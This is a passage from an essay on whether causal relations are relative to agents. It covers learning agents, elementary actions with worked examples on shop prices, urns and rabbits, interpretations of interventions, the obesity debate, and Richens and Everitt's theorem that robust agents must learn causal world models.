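This rule changes what the agent does but doesn't give it a model that predicts the results. To provide one, Milburn and colleagues add a switch with an adjustable weight and bias. The switch uses the actuator's record to predict the sensor's, and each error changes the weight and bias. For this hill the weight becomes negative, which represents the rule that the sensor's record is the opposite of the actuator's. If the hill were high enough to return every particle, or low enough to let every particle over, the agent's choice of energy would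 make no difference to what came back. The weight would then go to zero, and the agent would have no effective strategy to learn.

The agent's bias in time comes from its hardware. A sensor normally rests in a low-energy state until something outside pushes it into a higher one, while an actuator rests in a high-energy state and releases energy when it acts. Learning also gives off heat. The agent can therefore act only in the direction of increasing entropy and have records only of the other direction, so the arrows in its model always run from its actuators to its sensors. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, showed that reversing time in the equations turns sensors into actuators and vice versa. In the reversed version of the hill example, the agent would still learn that low-energy particles come back. Milburn and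 Shrapnel speculate that no agent could tell from such local experience which way time runs in the universe as a whole.

Two agents of this type will almost certainly have different records, because they fire their particles at random. But if they have the same hardware and surroundings, their settings will end up in the same narrow range, so they will have learned the same relation. Milburn and colleagues say such agents share a perspective. This gives Popa's uniformity a physical basis, at least for agents of one kind.

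They go further and claim that causal relations are just the settings inside the learning machine. This is hard to reconcile with their account of learning. The settings start out random, and most of them give wrong predictions. Those predictions are wrong because they don't match what the hill does to the particles, which it does before any agent has learned about it. It would be more natural to say that the settings represent a causal relation between the particle's energy and its return. The agent's hardware would then determine which relations the agent could represent, but not whether they held.

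Price's idea of an agent also includes deliberation, and Milburn and Shrapnel credit him with pointing out that the machine doesn't deliberate. It can pick its actions at random and still learn their effects, so it is a better model of intervening than of choosing.

### From useful concepts to varying facts

The agent-relative view has to show that causal facts vary between agents because causal concepts serve agents. Some concepts do support this kind of inference. "Poisonous" is useful because animals need to avoid being poisoned, and chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that don't hurt people. But "visible light" is useful because of our eyes, and the wavelength of a beam doesn't change when a creature with different eyes looks at it. So we can't tell from a concept's usefulness to agents whether the facts vary between them, and have to check that separately.

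We can test this with the barometer by imagining a creature that experiences time in reverse and watches our weather. It would see the needle's reading and the storm before the low pressure, so it would reverse both arrows in our graph and draw needle → pressure ← storm. In this graph, the needle and the storm have no common cause and neither influences the other, so they should be independent, but they are strongly correlated. The creature would have to add another arrow or accept an unexplained coincidence. Our graph avoids both because it makes pressure a common cause of the needle's reading and the storm.

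The philosopher Michael Dummett made a similar point in 1964 with a story, retold by Price, about intelligent trees that can observe but not act. They live in a world where processes run backwards. An apple forms in the soil around a pip, rolls along the ground, bounces and leaps up to join a branch. The trees couldn't explain from earlier conditions why the apple started rolling when it did, so they would have to explain events by what came later. Dummett concluded that even mere observers would discover a direction in nature. Menzies and Price deny that such trees would have our concept of a cause, but the trees could still discover this direction.

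A defender of perspectivalism can reply that the asymmetry is local. In a region where entropy grew the other way, the correlations would be reversed too. This is probably right, but it makes causal direction relative to a region, not to an agent. Similarly, "down" points in opposite directions in Spain and New Zealand, regardless of who is looking. Price's thought experiment reverses the creatures and their surroundings together, so we can't tell from it which reversal changes the causal direction.

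To separate them, Price would need agents that act in our region but have the opposite orientation. Milburn and Shrapnel's model seems to rule these out. The agents in it depend on low-entropy energy from their surroundings, and Milburn and Shrapnel conclude that an agent's direction in time must match that of its local environment. If so, any two agents that could both touch the same barometer would agree about which way time runs, although they might still be able to do different things to the barometer.

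## Can agents with different actions find opposite causal directions in one system?

One agent may be able to move a barometer's needle, while another can only pump air in and out of the room. If each infers cause and effect from its own actions, they might draw opposite causal arrows between the needle's position and the air pressure. Whether this can happen depends on what makes an action an intervention on one variable rather than another.

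### A circle in the definition of intervention

Under Woodward's definition, an intervention on X may affect other variables only through X. To know that holding a barometer's needle meets this condition, we need to know that the hand doesn't also change the air pressure, which is itself a causal fact. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) defines a direct intervention similarly, and notes that whether a decision is one depends on the causal relationships in the domain. So discovering a causal graph by intervening seems to require knowing part of the graph beforehand.

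*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) illustrates the problem with a box that has a row of knobs and a row of meters showing voltages. Suppose that turning knob 3 moves meters 3 and 5. The knob could act on voltage 3, which influences voltage 5, or on voltage 5, which influences voltage 3, or on both directly. Opening the box and following the wires might settle the matter. With the box shut, we would have to check that the knob affects only voltage 3 and whatever voltage 3 influences, which we don't yet know.

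Many variables have no physical connections that we can trace to find causal directions. Economists ask how gross national product affects employment, but it is hard to say which policies that raise gross national product intervene only on it and which also affect employment directly. One could draw no causal arrows between the variables within a system and study only the effects of actions on it, as an agent does when it learns a transition kernel. Janzing and Garrido Mejia find this approach clean, but they think it gives up on understanding the processes within the system.

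### Starting from elementary actions

Their way out is to start with a set of elementary actions and derive the arrows from it. X causes Y if every elementary action does one of two things:

- it changes P(X) and preserves P(Y | X), or
- it preserves P(X) and changes P(Y | X).

Actions of the first type then count as interventions on X, and actions of the second type as interventions on Y.

In one example, a child places a ball on a sloping track, and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. X is the starting position and Y is the speed. An older child tends to start the ball higher, which changes P(X) but not the speed that results from a given position. Moving the light barriers further along the track, where the ball has slowed down, changes P(Y | X) but not where children put the ball. So the position causes the speed. To change P(Y) while preserving P(X | Y), someone would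 have to change both the child's behaviour and the light barriers, and adjust the two changes to fit each other.

The barometer example shows why the definition usually gives only one direction. Suppose an action makes low pressure occur on 50% of days instead of 20%, without changing how likely storms are at each pressure. Storms then occur on 50% of days instead of 26%, and 90% of them come with low pressure instead of 69%. The action changes only one factor in P(pressure) P(storm | pressure) but both factors in P(storm) P(pressure | storm), so it can't be an elementary action if storms cause low pressure. Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove that changing only P(X) changes both P(Y) and P(X | Y) whenever X and Y have the same finite number of values, every combination of values is possible and the table of their joint probabilities has full rank (no row is a weighted sum of the others).

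The definition also has a version for single cases. An action on the cause X changes X and Y together according to a fixed rule y = m(x), and an action on the effect Y leaves X unchanged.

Both versions depend on which actions count as elementary. This is fairly obvious for the ball track, but Janzing and Garrido Mejia have no general test and say the answer has to come from outside their framework. They hope physics will help, since researchers in quantum computing already study how many basic operations a physical change requires.

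### Two chains of shops

In the clearest case of opposite directions, Y₁ copies X₁ and X₂ copies Y₂. The agents see only the averages X̄ = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and Ȳ = (Y₁ + Y₂)/2.

Suppose two chains of shops, X and Y, both sell bread in the north and the south of a country. In the north, Y copies X's price of $3, and in the south, X copies Y's price of $5. Newspapers print only each chain's national average, which is $4 for both. Ann can influence prices in the north and Ben in the south. Either can make a chain stop copying and charge a different price.

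| Action | Average at chain X | Average at chain Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | $4 | $4 |
| Ann raises X's northern price by $2 | $5 | $5 |
| Ann raises Y's northern price by $2 | $4 | $5 |
| Ben raises Y's southern price by $2 | $5 | $5 |
| Ben raises X's southern price by $2 | $5 | $4 |

Ann finds that raising chain X's average also raises chain Y's, but raising chain Y's average leaves chain X's unchanged. She concludes that X̄ causes Ȳ. Ben finds the reverse and concludes that Ȳ causes X̄. Both have correctly applied the definition to their own actions.

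The size of the effect is as unsettled as its direction, because chain X can raise its average price by $1 in many ways. If X charges $2 more in the north, chain Y's average rises by $1. If X charges $2 more in the south, Y's average doesn't change. Raising X's price by $1 in both places raises Y's average by 50 cents, and raising it by $4 in the north while cutting it by $2 in the south raises Y's average by $2. The effect can be any amount, depending on how X divides the change between north and south.

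A third person, Carla, who could take all four actions, would be able to move either average alone or both together. Seeing only the averages, she could conclude that neither causes the other and that something hidden causes both.

The global view can explain these results with one true graph. It has four prices and two arrows, one from X to Y in the north and one from Y to X in the south, and it predicts every row of the table. Ann's and Ben's models each match this graph for the actions of the person who uses it, but make wrong predictions about other actions. Ann would get Ben's results if she moved to the south, so the two don't disagree about any particular action. A defender of the global view would say that national averages are poor variables because they combine prices that have different effects.

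The agent-relative reply is that the question concerns the averages, and the four-price graph doesn't determine whether chain X's average drives chain Y's until somebody specifies how X's average is to change. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that here even the causal direction is "not a property of the system alone" and depends on which actions are available. Such variables are hard to avoid. Gross national product, consumer confidence and the temperature of a region are all aggregates, and chain X's northern price could itself be an average over fifty shops.

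Each side is partly right, but the example counts most against a simple form of the model-relative view, because Ann and Ben chose the same two variables and still got different arrows. To get a single answer, people must also specify which actions count as changing each variable. Once they do, the answer is objective, and it depends on a list of actions that anyone can read, not on who carries them out.

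Ann and Ben chose the same two variables but still got different causal arrows. To get a single answer, people also have to specify which actions count as changing each variable. The answer is then objective, and it depends on a list of actions that anyone can read, not on who carries them out.

### The urn and the rabbits

In the shop example, ordinary arrows between prices underlie the averages. In another of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's examples, any underlying arrows are harder to see. An urn holds blue and red balls, with more in a reserve outside. The four elementary actions are shown here for an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour.

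| Action | Blue balls | Red balls |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a red ball with a blue one | 11 | 9 |
| Replace a blue ball with a red one | 9 | 11 |
| Add a red ball | 10 | 11 |
| Remove a red ball | 10 | 9 |

Replacing a ball with one of the other color changes both numbers but preserves the rule red = 20 − blue. Adding or removing a red ball changes the rule, for instance to red = 21 − blue, but leaves the number of blue balls the same. So by the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. Changing only the number of blue balls takes two actions, such as adding a red ball and then replacing it with a blue one.

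This result is odd because replacing a ball treats the two colours alike. The replacement counts as an intervention on blue only because the other actions add and remove red balls. If they added and removed blue balls instead, the arrow would point from red to blue. With many colours in a chain, where each action replaces a ball with one of the next colour, the direction of every arrow depends on whether balls enter and leave at the first colour or the last. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this conflicts with the usual idea that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, but they accept the conflict for causal relations this abstract.

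If independent coin tosses decide which actions happen, LiNGAM, a standard method for inferring causal direction from the shape of the random variation in data, would also point the arrow from blue to red. But a defender of the global view can give a description of the urn without that arrow, in which replacing a ball changes both numbers and adding a red one changes only the red number. This description predicts the same results and also covers somebody dropping in a blue ball from outside, a case where the model with the arrow wrongly predicts that the red number would fall.

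The direction can even flip when the actions stay the same. A hutch holds ten rabbits, each of which would like to eat 100 grams of food a day. X is the total amount they eat and Y is the amount per rabbit. The keeper can change the number of rabbits, change the food supply or give the rabbits an appetiser that makes them hungrier. With invented numbers:

| | Total eaten, plenty of food | Per rabbit, plenty of food | Total eaten, shortage | Per rabbit, shortage |
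|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 g | 100 g | 600 g | 60 g |
| Five more rabbits | 1,500 g | 100 g | 600 g | 40 g |
| More food | 1,000 g | 100 g | 800 g | 80 g |
| Appetiser | 1,200 g | 120 g | 600 g | 60 g |

When food is plentiful, giving the rabbits an appetiser raises both the total amount eaten and the amount eaten per rabbit, while adding rabbits raises only the total. The amount per rabbit therefore causes the total. When food is scarce, adding food raises both amounts, while adding rabbits changes only the amount per rabbit, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

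A single equation covers both cases, with the total eaten equal to the smaller of the food supplied and the number of rabbits multiplied by what each wants. Two keepers who disagreed about the direction could settle it by looking in the food bowl, so direction in this example depends more on circumstances than on agents. It is also doubtful whether there should be an arrow at all, since the amount per rabbit is by definition the total divided by the number of rabbits. Janzing and Garrido Mejia discuss a similar case, in which the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24. Nobody can add an hour of exercise without taking an hour from something else, so the effect of exercise alone on health isn't well defined.

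Gas in a cylinder with a movable lid is a more physical example. If we put weights on the lid, we set the pressure and the volume adjusts, whereas if we clamp the lid at a chosen height, we set the volume and the pressure adjusts. We can't do both at once, because the lid is either free or clamped. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* notes more generally that when variables influence each other, there may not be a separate intervention for each.

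Causal direction can also differ between individual events and daily totals. At a cigarette machine, inserting money causes a packet to come out. Over a day, however, talking smokers out of buying reduces both the number of packets sold and the money taken, while a slight change in price alters only the money. By the definition, the daily number of packets therefore causes the daily amount of money, even though each customer pays before getting a packet.

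### When the actions become variables

Janzing and Garrido Mejia's main defence of such abstract arrows is that they fit into larger graphs. Suppose an attendant replaces a red ball with a blue one on each warm day and does the reverse on each cold day. Every evening he also tosses a coin to decide whether to add or remove a red ball. His actions now have causes of their own, and we can put those causes in the graph:

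temperature → blue balls → red balls ← coin

This graph has testable consequences, and they hold. The coin tosses are independent of the number of blue balls, and once we know the number of blue balls, the month's temperatures give no further information about the number of red ones. Janzing and Garrido Mejia show that this works in general. If we draw an arrow from whatever controls an elementary action to the variable that the action intervenes on, and the resulting graph has no loops, the probabilities factorise along the whole graph. People who hesitate to say that blue balls cause red ones can still use the arrow from blue to red to connect the urn to thermometers and coins.

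The boundary between the agent and the system also depends on which variables we include. Suppose pressure affects cloud cover, which affects storms, and somebody seeds the clouds. In a graph with all three variables, seeding is an intervention on cloud cover. If we leave cloud cover out, seeding changes the probability of a storm given the pressure, so it becomes an intervention on storms. Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove that an action that changes one factor in the larger graph changes at most one in the smaller graph, as long as no omitted variable is a common cause of those that remain.

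These results apply to Ann's model and to Ben's model, but not to a simple union of the two. If we add both agents' actions to one graph and keep both of their arrows, X̄ causes Ȳ and Ȳ causes X̄, which is a loop. We can remove the loop by drawing arrows from some of the actions to both averages directly, but then neither average causes the other. The larger graph settles the dispute by deleting the arrow that each agent believed in. (The general conditions for combining models come later.)

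### Reading an experiment to suit the model

If an agent can decide which of its actions count as interventions, it can prevent evidence from refuting any causal model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will vary as before. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A now always equals 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until B equals 5 and A varies as before, and Sofia concludes that she was right.

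Sofia would have "confirmed" her model even if B caused A, because she accepts an experiment only when it gives the result she predicted. Similar reasoning can protect the false model in which a barometer's needle drives the pressure and the pressure drives storms. When somebody holds the needle low and storms stay at 26%, a believer can make the model fit perfectly by saying that the person also intervened on the pressure, making it low on 20% of days regardless of the needle.

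Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish the actions people take in the world from the interventions in a model, and they call a rule for matching the two an interpretation. Under Sofia's interpretation, an action counts as an intervention if and only if it produces the probabilities that the model predicts for that intervention. They prove that, under this rule, every model that fits the passive observations is valid for every intervention, so no experiment can refute such a model.

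One might hope to avoid this by laying down sensible rules for interpretations. Jørgensen and colleagues consider these four:

1. If an action produces exactly what the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. If an action counts as two interventions, the model must predict the same result for both.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
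4. An action that creates dependencies ruled out by the graph doesn't count as an intervention.

The impossibility result is that any interpretation that follows all four rules is Sofia's, at least for actions that change the probabilities. If an action creates no forbidden dependencies, the model predicts exactly the action's result for some intervention, perhaps a complicated one on many variables. Rule 3 lets us add this intervention to our list, and by rule 1 the action counts as that intervention. By rule 2, the action can then count as another intervention only if the model predicts the same result for both. So the action never counts as an intervention whose predicted result is wrong.

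To test a model, we have to give up one of the rules. We could drop rule 1 and accept only interventions that cut a variable off from all its causes, or drop rule 2 and require the model to account for every variable that an action changes. If we drop rule 2, the barometer experiment refutes the false model, because holding the needle low counts as an intervention on the needle, whatever else it does.

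But this interpretation can also favour the wrong arrow. In one of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two variables are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree 60% of the time. A model with the arrow Z₁ → Z₂ generates the data, but every available action changes both variables. For example, one action sets Z₂ to 1 and also makes Z₁ equal 1 with probability 0.6. The actions are tuned to look like interventions on single variables in a model with the arrow Z₂ → Z₁. An agent limited to these actions would reject the model that generated the data and accept the reversed one, which would correctly predict the effects of every action it could take. Unlike Ann and Ben, this agent isn't looking at averages. A defender of the global view can call the example a conspiracy, and some researchers have proposed that real interventions are never tuned to one another in this way, but the agent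 couldn't check that assumption with its own actions.

Another option is to count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention, which is close to Janzing and Garrido Mejia's idea of an elementary action. Jørgensen and colleagues show that whether a model is correct can then depend on how simplicity is measured. For example, suppose there are six positions in a row, where 1, 3 and 5 give a reward and 2, 4 and 6 give a penalty. A model predicts that going left, to positions 1 to 3, earns a reward two times out of three. The model is right if the simplest way of going left is to pick one of the three at random. But if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, and position 2 is the closest, going left always earns a penalty and the model is wrong.

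Scientists mostly rely on shared conventions about what counts as a proper experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that these conventions may not hold when a language model proposes an experiment and a human carries it out.

### Does obesity have an effect of its own?

Epidemiologists have argued about this problem for years. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman criticised studies of how obesity affects mortality because the researchers hadn't specified how people's body mass index was supposed to change. Different ways of changing it may lead to different death rates, even if they result in the same index. They thought researchers should ask about the effects of things people can do, such as changing their diet.

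Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that they confuse the effect of a condition with the effect of the means used to produce it. He takes do(obesity = x) to be a minimal, hypothetical change that doesn't depend on how anyone would bring it about. He imagines "Lady Nature" performing the experiment, for example by raising the fat content of a certain muscle by 1%. To find the effect of a diet, we can ask about do(diet) instead, and we can answer both questions with a good enough model.

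Pearl compares this with smoking. Researchers can vary cigarette advertising more easily than smoking, but they want to know what smoking does to the lungs because that is a stable biological fact, whereas people's responses to advertisements vary between cultures. He also notes that we can't change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas in it, yet we still say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is. He says Hernán and Taubman's standard would imply that blood pressure has no well-defined effect on any organ.

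Whether Pearl's reply succeeds depends on why the methods of losing weight have different effects. Suppose exercise lowers mortality more than dieting does for the same weight loss. If this is because exercise also strengthens the heart, Pearl is right. The graph has one arrow from exercise to obesity and another from exercise to mortality, and the effect of obesity is what remains when we hold exercise fixed. But exercise and dieting might instead remove fat from different parts of the body, and fat might be more dangerous in some parts than in others. Then "obesity" is an aggregate, like a chain's average price, and even an ideal intervention can't change it without changing how much fat is in particular parts of the body.

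Pearl partly anticipates this. He agrees that body mass index is a coarse measure and that obesity should ideally be represented by a list of many factors, and he assumes we can model their joint effect. Like the four-price graph, the list gives every method of losing weight a definite effect. But it does so by replacing the variable the studies were about, so Hernán and Taubman still have a point about studies that use the index alone.

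In a simplified model from Jørgensen and colleagues, each unit of LDL ("bad" cholesterol) raises a heart disease score by 2, while each unit of HDL ("good" cholesterol) lowers it by 1. In passive data, each extra unit of total cholesterol is associated with a half-point increase in the score, but adding a unit of either kind doesn't have that effect. Suppose every action adds either LDL or HDL. Under the interpretation that a model must account for each variable an action changes, no model of total cholesterol and heart disease is then valid, whichever way the arrow points.

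Pearl's best argument for effects that don't depend on the method is that knowing them lets us judge new methods. If someone offers us a miracle drug that reduces obesity, and we know that obesity has no effect on anything we care about, we can turn the drug down without testing it, which an agent that knew only the effects of diet and exercise could not do. But this works only if every component of obesity is harmless, and a component can be harmful even when the total has no apparent effect. In the cholesterol model, a diet that adds one unit of LDL and two of HDL raises total cholesterol by three and leaves the heart disease score unchanged. Someone who had tried only that diet might conclude that cholesterol was harmless, and would then be wrong about a drug that raised LDL alone.

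## Must an agent that adapts to changed environments have learned the true causal graph?

The robot with the reversed arrow correctly predicted the effects of its own actions, but its predictions would have been wrong as soon as somebody else lowered the air pressure. An agent that kept making good decisions through every change of this kind seems to need the right arrows. Richens and Everitt proved a version of this claim.

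The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. As Richens and Everitt point out, Conant and Ashby proved only that some best controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, which a trivial controller can do. The theorem doesn't show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often read it that way. Richens and Everitt offer their own result as a more precise, causal version.

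### A causal graph with a decision in it

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's task with a causal influence diagram. This is a causal Bayesian network with a decision D, a utility U that measures how well things turn out, and chance variables C for everything else. Arrows into the decision show what the agent sees before it chooses. The diagram doesn't specify the probabilities of the decision. The agent sets them with a policy, π(d | pa_D), which gives the probability of each decision given what the agent sees.

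Every arrow in a causal influence diagram has to be causal. Older work on influence diagrams often required this only for variables downstream of the decision, according to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019). That weaker requirement is close to requiring that the model match the world only on the effects of the agent's own actions.

Suppose a forecaster bets each evening on whether there will be a storm the next day. Her bet is the decision D, the pressure and the weather are chance variables, and her utility U is 1 if the bet matches the weather and 0 otherwise. If she reads a barometer before betting, the diagram also has an arrow from the barometer reading to her bet.

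The environment then changes through what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value alone. Holding the needle low is one example, and swapping the labels on the dial is another. Repairing the barometer so that it makes fewer errors isn't a local intervention, because the correction would have to depend on the pressure. The restriction avoids assuming the graph that the theorem is supposed to recover. If the weather depends on the pressure, making the pressure depend on the weather would create a loop, so we would need to know the arrows in the graph to know whether such a change was possible.

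A mixture of local interventions applies one of them at random, with fixed probabilities. If each intervention sets every variable, a mixture can produce any joint distribution over the variables.

The theorems assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect any chance variable that goes on to affect the utility. Betting on the weather and labelling images satisfy this assumption, but steering a robot doesn't. The theorems also assume that the best policy depends on the probabilities of the environment's states. This assumption fails for a gambler who wins whatever the weather, because the gambler can ignore it.

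Theorem 1 then applies to almost all environments. If we know the variables, the utility function and the best policy for every mixture of local interventions, we can work out the causal graph and the probabilities for all the ancestors of the utility, meaning every variable with a path of arrows leading to the utility.

### Working out the graph from an agent's bets

Take an agent that bets on a variable Y, which is either 0 or 1, and wins one point if it is right. We want to know whether another variable, X, influences Y. We tell the agent that with probability q somebody will set Y to 1, and that otherwise somebody will set X to 1 and leave Y alone. Let p stand for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), which we don't know. The overall probability is

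P(Y = 1) = q + (1 − q)p

If q is close to 1, the agent should bet on 1. Suppose it bets on 0 when q is zero. As we raise q, the bet must flip at the point where the two outcomes are equally likely, so q + (1 − q)p = 1/2, which gives

p = (1/2 − q) / (1 − q)

If the bet flips at q = 2/7, then p = (3/14) / (5/7) = 0.3. (If the agent bets on 1 even when q is zero, we can do the same thing with an intervention that sets Y to 0.)

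We then repeat the questions with X set to 0. If the bet flips at 2/7 again, X does not influence Y. If it flips at 3/8, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is 0.2, so X influences Y. In that case, we have found a causal arrow and two probabilities without observing X or Y.

A forecaster with a correct model of the barometer would switch to betting on a storm at a q of about 0.32 whether somebody held the needle low or high, because the chance of a storm is 0.26 in both cases. She would switch at about 0.44 if somebody held the pressure high, and would bet on a storm even at a q of zero if somebody held it low. The robot with the reversed arrow would bet on fair weather when told that somebody had lowered the pressure, and would win 10% of the time instead of 90%.

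The full proof works backwards from the utility. Suppose warm seas lower the pressure, and we already know that storms follow low pressure 90% of the time and high pressure 10% of the time. We set the sea temperature to warm, let the pressure and weather respond, and find that the forecaster changes its forecast at a q of about 0.14. This implies that the probability of a storm is 0.42, so the probability of low pressure when the sea is warm must be (0.42 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4. We can then look for the causes of the sea temperature. Some variables, such as the needle, affect the utility only because the agent looks at them. To find their causes, we hide the agent's other inputs and work backwards in the same way.

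To find a variable's parents, we change each of the other variables in turn while holding the rest of them fixed. This works even if a thermostat exactly compensates for an open window, because we hold the heating fixed when we open the window.

Exceptions remain, which is why the theorem covers "almost all" environments. In Richens and Everitt's example, X → Y → U, Y has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance x, and U = D + Y. Changing X changes the spread of Y but not the expected utility of any decision, so the agent's choices don't reveal the arrow from X to Y. Such cases need exact values, so if we drew an environment's probabilities and utilities at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of hitting one would be zero. But people sometimes choose a utility that has this effect. For example, a forecaster whose penalty is the square of her error should always guess the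 mean, so her guesses would never reveal a cause that affected only the variance.

Surprisingly, the choices of one agent with one goal determine all the effects of interventions on the utility's ancestors, including ones the agent never sees. However, they leave open what would have happened on a particular day under different conditions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) places the theorem at the interventional level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, and its own related result also does not extend to counterfactuals without further assumptions.

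### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent chooses perfectly after every intervention. Theorem 2 shows that we can still recover an approximate model if each policy's regret is at most δ. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

In the betting example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 points could flip anywhere between q = 0.25 and q = 0.32. If we treated the flip as exact, we would estimate p at somewhere between 0.26 and 0.33, when its true value is 0.3. With a regret of up to 0.1, that range roughly doubles, to 0.22–0.36. Such an agent might also flip at the same point for X = 0, where the true probability is 0.2, and we would then miss the arrow. The method in the proof includes an arrow only when the difference is too large to be explained by the possible errors, so it never adds a false arrow but may leave out weak ones.

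Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables and a decision with two options, with random probabilities, a random utility function and an arrow between the variables in a random direction. They simulated an imperfect agent by calculating the best decision and then choosing at random whenever the worse one fell within the allowed regret. When that regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention, the method still found the right graph in about 90% of environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing the direction. The errors seemed to grow more slowly than the regret. However, no agent learned anything in this experiment, because the simulated choices came from the true model with noise added. The result is therefore evidence that the method tolerates noise,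 but only weak evidence about trained agents.

A forum post, *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, argues that the proof of Theorem 2 relies on three assumptions that the paper doesn't state. The imperfect agent's choices must not be random, its regret must be small for each observation and not just on average, and the points at which it changes its decision must be only slightly shifted from the ideal ones. The post's author acknowledges that these might follow from the stated assumptions. In the simple bet, random choices do limited harm, because they can occur only between 0.25 and 0.32 if the regret is at most 0.05. The condition on averages may matter more, because a forecaster could have a small average regret and still bet badly whenever she saw a very rare reading.

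Conversely, by Theorem 3, anyone with a correct causal model that includes all common causes can find the best policy for any utility that depends on the model's variables, after any soft intervention. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error. So an agent that learned to bet on storms under every kind of change would have enough information to bet on the pressure too.

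### Hearing about the change

The agent in these theorems is a function that takes an intervention as input and returns a policy. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, an earlier post in the same series, objects that real agents must detect changes with senses that are part of the world, whereas this agent seems to perceive interventions from outside the causal graph. One of the paper's authors agreed in a reply that this is unnatural, but pointed out that adapting to an unannounced change is harder than adapting to an announced one. An agent that can adapt without announcements can ignore them when it gets them, so the theorem applies to it too.

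The reply is valid, but few agents will satisfy its condition. The agent in the betting example sees nothing before it bets, so if we didn't tell it q, it couldn't know when to flip and would sometimes have a large regret however good its causal model was. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies the harder problem, in which the agent isn't told about the change. The agent then has only its own history to go on, so any information about the environment has to be in its memory. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) starts with an agent that already has a causal model. The agent handles an unknown change by tracking the probability of each combination of current state and possible change.

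The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment is a more serious limit for a planning agent, which acts precisely in order to affect it. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version without it and applied it to repeated decisions by an agent that sees only part of the environment's state. They also give conditions under which one robust agent's choices reveal the whole model, along with the best policies for other agents in the same environment. (Richens and colleagues keep the environment the same and vary the agent's goals, which is the subject of the next section.)

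None of this explains how an agent could acquire the model. A learner with records of only the pressure and the weather can't tell which causes which without further assumptions, so it can't be sure of betting well after someone changes one of them. Records from a changed environment can help, because if someone alters the weather and the pressure readings then change too, the weather influences the pressure. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new environments implicitly requires causal discovery, and that training can't produce an adaptable agent if the training data don't determine the graph.

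### What kind of structure the agent has to match

Richens and Everitt describe what the agent has learned as a causal model of the process that generates its data. As regret falls to zero, the model we recover converges on the true one. This supports the global view in one respect. The forecaster cannot affect the weather, the pressure or the sea. She can only bet, but she must have the causal arrows between these variables right to bet well after every intervention. This counts against any version of the agent-relative view on which an agent's causal facts depend only on the actions available to it.

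If two agents both choose perfectly, their graphs also can't conflict, even when they cover different variables. The forecaster's bets reveal what causes storms but not what storms cause, because falling trees don't affect whether she wins. An insurer's choices would reveal what causes falling trees. Any parent of an ancestor of an agent's utility is itself an ancestor of that utility, so a variable that appears in both graphs has the same parents in both.

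But this result depends on assuming that there is a true graph. Richens and Everitt justify that assumption with Reichenbach's common cause principle, and they prove that the graph can be recovered from an agent's choices if there is one. The chains of shops show what can happen if there isn't. Suppose a trader bets on chain Y's average price after changes made by both Ann and Ben. No causal Bayesian network over the two averages predicts the results of both people's changes, so the theorem doesn't apply to the averages. It does apply to the four separate prices, but somebody has to choose those prices as the variables first.

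The theorist, not the agent, chooses the variables in the causal graph. *An Illustrated Summary* gives the example of questioning a person or a language model about sodium intake, blood pressure and stiff arteries, and then about diet, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. The same method would produce a different graph each time. The post concludes that neither graph is the agent's world model, which should have its own variables. On this reading, we learn which causal relations the agent's behaviour implies among the variables we have picked.

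The theorem also doesn't show how, or even whether, the agent represents the causal model, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes. Richens and Everitt claim that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, so that anyone could calculate one from the other. An enormous list of the best bet for every intervention would meet that standard. That is enough for an implicit world model, but someone could recover the graph from the list even if the list didn't contain it.

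D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, read the theorem in almost the opposite way. They say it shows that robust agents need an "approximate subjective causal model", and they regard the search for a unique true causal description of a system as ill-posed. "Approximate" is accurate for any agent with some regret. "Subjective" fits the choice of variables and the part of the graph relevant to each agent's goal, but not the arrows and probabilities within that part, which two perfect agents must share whatever their beliefs or histories. The theorem is therefore closest to the model-relative view.

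Even this conclusion depends on the agent coping with interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer interventions to reveal only part of the graph. For instance, if people only interfered with the needle, the robot could bet perfectly with the arrow in its causal model reversed.

### Predicting an agent from its past choices

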